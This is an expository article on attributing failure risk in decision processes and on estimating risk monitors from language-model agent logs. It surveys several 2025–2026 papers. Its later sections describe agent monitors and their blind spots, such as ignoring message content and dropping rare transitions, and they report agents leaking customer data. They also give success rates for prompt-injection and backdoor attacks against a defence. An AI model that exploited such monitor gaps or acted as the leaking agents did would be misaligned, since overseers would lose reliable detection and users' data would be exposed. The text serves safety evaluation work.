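In the main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treated a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted the assistant's advice to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead chosen vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 passes through what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and 0.446 through changes in the patient's condition.

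The second part could instead be measured separately, by changing the action and keeping all later actions as they were, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the two parts then don't always add up to the total. Their method changes the later actions first and the state transitions second, so its parts always add up. Any effect that needs both changes therefore counts towards the state transitions. The opposite order would also give parts that add up to the total, but it could split the total differently, so the 0.446 shouldn't be read as the effect of the patient's condition alone.

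They then use Shapley values to divide the part for later actions among the agents, and they divide the part for state transitions among the states of the run. Each state's share depends on how much uncertainty about the state-transition part would disappear if one knew how chance had played out in that state. For the sepsis patient, knowing what the patient's state would have been at step 13 would remove nearly all of this uncertainty.

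One test of the method used a grid where two agents deliver objects on the instructions of a language model. Some cells impose random penalties, which are much smaller if the agent carries an object of the right colour. When the experimenters forced one agent to pick up a different object, the method singled out exactly the four states where the agent crossed these cells. Nothing else in the grid was random, so the correct answer was known in advance.

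In simulations of 600 failed sepsis treatments, 8,728 alternative actions would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Measuring the clinician's and the assistant's later contributions separately gave totals that were off by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always added up correctly. The clinician's share fell to zero as the simulated clinician came to trust the assistant completely, as expected, since such a clinician never overrides it. In most runs of a second test with 437 actions, only a few states had a substantial share of the part of the effect attributed to state transitions. This suggests that a few moments are often enough to explain how chance shaped the result.

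In the five-state example, the agent chooses at most once per run, so the whole effect of any action passes through state transitions. If the agent went right at J and failed, going left would have prevented the failure, so the effect is 1.

The failure at C is harder to analyse. Suppose the agent went slowly and fell. The effect of going fast depends on whether it would have fallen anyway. If a loose stone gives way at any speed, it would have, and the effect is 0. If each speed has its own independent risks, going fast would have worked with probability 0.9. If the conditions that make a slow agent fall never trip a fast one, going fast would certainly have worked, and the effect is 1. All three cases fit the model's transition probabilities exactly, so no amount of data about how often each speed fails can distinguish them.

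Triantafyllou and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that hidden luck pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the action. Under this assumption, going fast would also have failed. They acknowledge that such assumptions often don't hold in practice, and suggest calculating a range of possible effects instead. Unless there is good reason to believe the assumption, it seems safer to report the range, even when it runs from 0 to 1, as it does here.

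### Showing whole paths to failure

All the measures so far assign numbers to single steps, but a person may find it easier to follow a whole sequence of steps. Rieder and colleagues, who sort states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, also show the paths by which a blocked action can lead to failure. In one of their driving examples, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 in the next step, and even braking will then lead to a collision within two more steps. A reader can check this explanation without knowing what a safety probability is.

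The program finds the most probable paths with an algorithm for computing the shortest route on a map. It converts each probability into a distance, so that likely transitions become short and unlikely ones long. It then lists the shortest paths until their combined probability exceeds the risk limit, and merges paths that start the same way into a tree.

In the five-state example, the only path from A to failure goes through C and has a probability of 0.05. One can also use paths to score each transition by the share of failing runs that include it. The transitions from A to C and from C to F would both score 1.

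Loops make the list of paths longer without adding much information. Suppose again that going slowly leaves the agent at C half of the time, and that it falls with probability 0.05 on each attempt. Starting from A, it falls on the first attempt with probability 0.025, on the second with probability 0.0125, on the third with probability 0.00625, and so on. It takes four paths to cover 90% of the failures, but they all end with the same slip, which a ranking of transitions would list once.

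The paths also depend on what the agent does after the blocked action. Rieder and colleagues assume that it then acts as safely as possible. This is the right assumption for justifying a block, since it shows that even the safest behaviour afterwards wouldn't reduce the risk enough. Someone judging a particular policy should instead list the paths in its induced Markov chain, so that the list includes failures caused by the policy's later mistakes.

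The risk categories help the user decide where to ask for paths, but they depend on how many steps ahead the calculation covers. Failure is two steps away from A, so a one-step calculation gives A no risk. The trees that explain the categories are easier to read in some environments than in others. On random icy grids where holes covered about 4% of the squares, the trees stayed small even for large grids. With 20% holes they grew, because squares close to several holes are harder to classify. Rieder and colleagues also had to supply useful concepts by hand, such as the distance to the nearest hole.

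### Which measure to use

The table compares the measures for three transitions that could lead to failure. It leaves out the split between later actions and state transitions, which applies to an action in a particular run.

| Transition | Value change | Sensitivity | Share of the rise of 0.11 | Share of failing runs that make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 1 |
| C to F | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 1 |
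| J to F, as a slip | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Value change is the best starting point for explaining a single run. It gives every step a number, the numbers add up to the result, and it needs no assumptions beyond the model. The counterfactual split is worth its extra assumptions when several people or machines share control and someone must decide who could have prevented the failure. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that a clinician may be able to predict how a patient will respond, but not how an unfamiliar AI assistant will. In their example, the clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action rather than all of it.

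A tester can find where an error in the model would be dangerous by multiplying each transition's sensitivity by how far off its estimated probability could be. Suppose the estimate for the fall at C could be wrong by 0.01, and the estimate for the transition from A to C by 0.2. The first error could add 0.005 to the failure probability and the second 0.02, so the tester should collect more data about A first, even though the transition from A to C has only a fifth of the sensitivity.

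Attribution is well suited to explaining a change in risk, for example after an update or a move to a new site. If the changes are very small, the sensitivities give nearly the same answer with less work. Paths are most useful for convincing someone that a specific action is too risky, as long as a few paths account for most of the probability.

### What it costs to rank transitions

A ranking of transitions is much longer than a ranking of states. For the bridge-maintenance policy that Gross checked, it would have about 227,000 entries, too many for anyone to read. Grouping transitions that have the same cause shortens the list. In the largest grid world that Badings and colleagues analysed, 3.84 million transitions depended on as few as 100 types of terrain, which is a manageable number to rank.

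The rankings also depend on probabilities that are often uncertain. If the true chance of falling at C were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the sensitivity of the transition from A to C would also be 0.3, three times the figure in the table. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate such probabilities from data, which is to compute a confidence interval for each transition. The five-state example has 125 possible combinations of state, action and next state, so for all the intervals to be right at once with a probability of 95%, each one could be wrong with a probability of only 0.05 / 125 = 0.0004. After 500 crossings of C with 50 falls, a single 95% interval would extend about 0.026 either side of 0.1, and the stricter interval about 0.047.

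Actions that the policy never takes are a bigger problem. If the logs contain no example of going fast at C, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 1.

Shared causes also help in estimating transition probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. How much each channel matters depends on the rover's position in a known way, but the channels' reliability is unknown. Observations in one place therefore narrow the estimates everywhere else, even for transitions that nobody has observed. In their experiments, this gave substantially tighter estimates than treating each transition separately. The method requires knowing how the probabilities are related, and a wrong assumption could make the estimates precise but false. Finding the best policy under such linked uncertainties is also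 NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use conservative approximations.

A third difficulty is that the agent may be able to avoid a dangerous transition only by acting earlier. The transition from C to F has a large score on every measure, but nothing the agent does at C makes a fall less likely. Suppose we add a second action at A, a detour that always leads to J, but the agent's policy is still to take the usual route. The most dangerous transition is still C to F, but the decision that needs to change is at A.

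Value change can find this decision if the values come from the safest policy, which takes the detour and has a safety probability of 1 from A. Taking the usual route then scores −0.05, which counts as skill. Landing in C scores −0.05 and falling scores −0.9, and both count as luck. In the failing run, these changes take the safety probability from 1 to 0 (1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.9 = 0). Over many runs the luck averages out to 0, which leaves the −0.05 at A. This equals the policy's avoidable risk, since the policy fails with probability 0.05 and the detour never fails.

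## Estimating both rankings from the logs of language-model agents

Nobody has a ready-made table of transition probabilities for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model picks actions such as reading files, running code or sending email. Its operators do have logs, though, and can use them to estimate the induced Markov chain:

1. Define a small set of states and a rule that assigns each moment of a run to one of them.
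2. Count how often each state follows each other state.
3. Divide each count by the number of steps recorded from the first of the two states. If the agent in the five-state example crossed C 500 times and fell 50 times, the estimate for C to F is 0.1.
4. Compute each state's risk of reaching a violation within h steps.
5. Check the predictions on held-out runs, which played no part in the counting.

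The fourth step uses the averaging rule again. The risk R is 1 in the violated state and, with no steps left, 0 everywhere else. Otherwise

R(s, h) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, s′) × R(s′, h − 1)

Like any induced chain, this one leaves out the actions the agent never takes, so it can rank states by risk but not by action-value spread.

### Safety states and transition counts

*SafetyDrift* (March 2026) applies this procedure to an agent built on Claude Sonnet. The agent attempted 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten in each of four categories: data handling, research and communication, system administration, and debugging code. It attempted each task five to ten times, which gave 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps.

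The state records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels. Reading a sensitive file is "mild", reading credentials is "elevated", and running code after reading credentials is "critical". The level becomes "violated" when the state combines sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action, as when the agent emails out customer records. A run that reaches this level stays there, because the action can't be undone.

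The 285 runs set aside for estimation contained 2,375 transitions, which gave these probabilities per step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In this chain, every agent violates safety if it runs for long enough, because the chain has no state for finishing the task and a violation is the only way out. If we left G out of the five-state example in the same way, every recorded exit from C would lead to F, and C's risk would rise from 0.1 to 1. *SafetyDrift* notes that real agents finish and stop, so it relies on risks over a limited number of steps instead. Those risks will still be too high for runs that are about to end.

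The number of steps also affects the ranking of transitions. Applying the failure sum to the table, for a run that starts safe, gives these approximate shares of all violations:

| Transition | Share within 8 steps | Share with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mild to violated | 63% | 35% |
| Elevated to violated | 29% | 24% |
| Critical to violated | 8% | 41% |

Without a time limit, critical states rank highest because an agent that enters one stays there for about 14 steps on average. The recorded runs lasted at most 25 steps, so the eight-step ranking is more useful here.

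### Why "mild" looked worse than "critical"

An agent in a mild state had a 13% chance per step of jumping straight to a violation. Its chance of reaching one within five steps was 46.3%, compared with 29.5% from a critical state. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% intervals for direct jumps don't overlap (11% to 16% from mild states, 5% to 10% from critical ones).

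The task categories explain much of this. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs did. Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, while critical states were spread over all four categories. *SafetyDrift* therefore estimated a separate chain for each category and reports that the risk of violation then rose with the state's risk level, as expected. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from mild states and 96.9% from elevated ones. In the two technical categories, it was below 5% from every state.

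Pooling different kinds of task can reverse the order of two risks, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In a made-up example, the five-step risk in communication tasks is 0.85 from mild states and 0.95 from critical ones, and in technical tasks it is 0.02 and 0.04. If half of the mild states but only a quarter of the critical ones come from communication tasks, the pooled risk is 0.44 for mild states and 0.27 for critical ones, even though critical states are more dangerous in both kinds of task.

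So the label "mild" covers agents with very different prospects, and the Markov assumption fails because the next step depends on the task, which the state leaves out. Adding the category to the state fixes that. But the labels also reflect somebody's judgement of how serious a situation is, which may differ from how close it is to a violation. Under the twelve rules, an agent that has only read a sensitive file can commit a violation by sending one email, and so can an agent that has read credentials and run code.

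The rules also ignore the order of events. Suppose an agent emails a harmless greeting, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently overwrites another file. The record shows network use, sensitive data and an irreversible action, so the run counts as a violation although nothing leaked. *SafetyDrift* acknowledges the related problem that its labels ignore what an email says, so some communication runs may have counted as violations although the agent had removed everything sensitive.

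The transition counts are limited by the experimenters' choice of tasks, since the 13% is an average over that mix. A company whose agents mostly look after servers would see a much lower figure, and "mild to violated" might not top its ranking. Splitting the counts by category helps but leaves less data for each estimate. The two technical categories had six violating runs between them, too few to rank their states. With 2 violations in 67 debugging runs, even the overall violation rate for debugging could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

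### Checking the chain on new runs

*SafetyDrift* turned the four chains into a monitor that raises an alarm when the risk from the current state passes a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

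A much simpler rule would do as well as the monitor. The held-out runs had the same mix of categories and violations as the rest, so 36 of the 38 violating runs and 4 of the 34 safe ones should have come from communication and data handling. An alarm on every run in those two categories, and on no others, would catch 94.7% of the violating runs and give false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. The monitor's risk levels may still help to time the alarm, but its detection rate is no evidence that they add information beyond the category.

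Consistent with this reading, using the previous risk level as well as the current one raised the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6% but did not change the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates. The higher accuracy shows that the chain isn't strictly Markov.

The check was also fairly easy because it held out runs rather than tasks, so most held-out runs repeated a task that had already contributed to the counts. Holding out whole tasks would show whether the estimates carry over to new tasks. Another useful check is whether the probabilities are calibrated. Of the visits to which the chain assigns a risk of about 46%, roughly 46% should eventually lead to a violation.

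The estimates depend heavily on who defines the states. In *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), experts write true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on", and each combination of answers is a state. The monitor estimates a Markov chain over these states and steps in when the probability of staying safe falls too low. In tests with a simulated household agent, prompting the agent again at these moments cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level.

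### States that matter to the description

States can also be derived from the logs automatically. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's latest activity, such as "search" or "edit", as its state and draws a transition wherever one activity directly followed another. The diagrams for twelve public collections of agent runs had only 7 to 43 states each. Fit, measured as the share of steps in new runs that a diagram allows, was at least 0.997 on every collection.

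They then score a state's importance by how far the fit drops when they remove that state. In SWE-smith, a collection of coding runs, the system message and the user message each made up 1.9% of visits, but removing them lowered the fit by 1.000 and 0.979, respectively. Tool output made up 47.2% of visits and scored slightly lower, at 0.937. In SWE-agent, another collection of coding runs, the edit state made up 16.6% of visits and scored 0.344.

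The two rare states probably score so highly because they come at the start of each run. A share of 1.9% is about one step in fifty, as expected for messages that appear only once per run. Without the first message the replay can't begin, and without the second it stops after one step out of about fifty, which would account for the 0.979.

This is a sensible measure of how important a state is to the description, but it has little to do with safety. In the five-state example, removing A would lower the fit by 1, and removing either J or C would lower it by 0.33. The failure state, F, would rank last, because removing it would take away only the last of three steps in 5% of runs and lower the fit by 0.017.

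Cho and colleagues also score transitions, multiplying how often each one occurs by the difference in success associated with it. This score takes outcomes into account, but the highest-scoring transitions are those in tight loops, such as editing a file and reading the result, which occurs about 13 times per run. A transition that occurs once in a thousand runs will score close to zero, even if it is disastrous.

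The diagram may omit rare transitions. To remove one-off digressions, the method drops any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only transition out of its state. In 20 runs of the five-state example, we would expect one fall at C. If exactly one occurred, the method would delete it, and the diagram would show a policy that never fails.

The automatic states predict well which runs will fail. Cho and colleagues compared their method with their own version of Wang and Wei's on five collections, measuring how often a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. Their features averaged 0.82 and Wang and Wei's method averaged 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. However, Wang and Wei's method was tested without its expert-written statements, which didn't exist for these collections, and the failures were mostly unfinished tasks rather than harm.

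### How many runs does a rare transition need?

Suppose a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of missing it n times in a row is 0.999^n, and for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the tester needs about 3,000 visits to the state where the transition can happen. If only one run in ten reaches that state, the tester needs about 30,000 runs.

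Seeing every transition takes longer. Cho and colleagues prove that if runs are independent and each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, then (1/p) × ln(r/δ) runs are enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions and δ = 0.05, that is 693 runs when p = 0.01 and about 6,900 when p = 0.001.

By the same reasoning, an empty cell is weak evidence that a transition is impossible. If a transition hasn't occurred in n chances, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *SafetyDrift* recorded no direct jump from safe to violated, but the width of its intervals implies only about 600 steps from safe states, so the true probability could be as high as about 0.5% per step.

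Seeing a transition once also gives only a rough estimate of its probability. One occurrence in 3,000 chances is compatible with a probability anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. This uncertainty matters more when the failure probability is more sensitive to that transition.

Wang and Wei deal with empty cells by smoothing, which means adding a small constant to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If 500 visits to J all led to G, adding 1 to each of J's two possible transitions would put the probability of reaching F at 1/502, or about 0.002, which is better than treating the transition as impossible. But if the logs contained only five visits to J, the estimate would be 1/7, and J would look more dangerous than C even though the logs recorded no failures from J. Before acting on a ranking, one should therefore check whether its top entries stay at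 the top when the constant is smaller.

An October 2026 experiment in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) shows how rarity hinders a learner that can choose its own actions. The algorithm could choose between a safe action and one that earned more but sometimes led to a state where every available action broke the safety limit. It had to discover this risk from noisy measurements.

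| Probability of the bad state | Tries of the unsafe action | Visits to the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 117.1 | 46.5 |
| 0.20 | 230.1 | 46.5 |
| 0.10 | 471.0 | 46.5 |
| 0.05 | 931.9 | 46.5 |

These are averages over 20 repetitions. The algorithm needed 46.5 visits to recognise the bad state however rare it was, so the number of tries grew in proportion to the state's rarity. At a probability of 0.001, the same pattern would mean about 46,500 tries. The algorithm also needed more visits when the danger was less obvious. It took 214.1 visits when the costs in the bad state exceeded the limit by 0.1, compared with 26.0 when they exceeded it by 0.3. Repeated violations are tolerable in a simulation, but few operators could accept even 46 real leaks.

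### Sampling ahead

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of an agent's next step by sampling possible results rather than counting transitions. It models the agent's workflow as an MDP whose state includes the user's request, everything the agent has produced or observed so far, and a running total of risk. Such a state practically never recurs, so there would be practically no repeated transitions to count. The method draws 200 possible results of the next step and scores the risk of each, using fixed rules and a language model. It then takes a weighted average of the worst 5%, with the most weight on the very worst. If this average exceeds what remains of a risk budget for the whole workflow, the method rejects the step and tries another action.

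The tests, published in November 2026, used three kinds of attack on agents built on four language models. The figures are average success rates for the attacker:

| Attack | No defence | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 85.19% | 35.19% |

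Performance without an attack stayed about the same (63.63% with the defence, 61.81% without). When Pan and colleagues used an ordinary average instead of the worst 5%, attacks of the first two kinds succeeded 79% and 47% of the time, so nearly all of the protection was lost. This is good evidence that averages hide what matters in a single step.

It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because an attack that succeeds three times in four is a common failure, and many attacks still succeeded. A sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including a 1-in-1,000 outcome. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. The method already more than doubled the computation, so drawing that many samples at every step would require far more.

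### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Language models are used so widely that rare failures are hard to ignore. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events nobody saw during development will become prominent in deployment.

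Importance sampling makes rare events common in a test, then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful answers. A second model, called the proposal, generates the answers, and each answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Averaging these weights over all the answers, with harmless answers counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of answering harmfully.

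Suppose a slip has probability 0.001 and the proposal raises this to 0.5. About 500 of 1,000 samples then contain the slip, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, and it is typically off by about 3%. With ordinary sampling, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 samples contains the slip.

An estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal rarely samples one way of failing, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose there are two kinds of slip, each with probability 0.0005, and the proposal makes the first common but lowers the second to 0.00001. About 99 times in 100, a test with 1,000 samples will include no slips of the second kind, so it will give about half the true risk with a misleadingly small estimated error. In the remaining case, a single sample will have a weight of 50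 and push the estimate to about fifty times the true value. Testers should therefore try several proposals and distrust any estimate that depends on a few samples with large weights.

Weighted ensemble sampling does not require training a second model as a proposal. It starts many answers with the original model and, while the model is still writing, shifts computation towards the answers that look most informative about the rare event. The tester still needs some way to recognise that an unfinished answer is heading towards a failure.

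A tester with many prompts also has to decide which ones to run more times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with a few runs of every prompt and uses the remaining runs on prompts where the first ones may have missed a failure. This suits a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible. But because this method runs some prompts more than others, the raw share of failing runs would no longer estimate how often the agent fails in normal use.

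All of these methods require running the model again, so they can't extract rare failures from logs that don't contain them. Testing an agent also requires a safe copy of its tools and files. The tester doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities if the proposal changes only what the agent writes, because those probabilities then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancel out.
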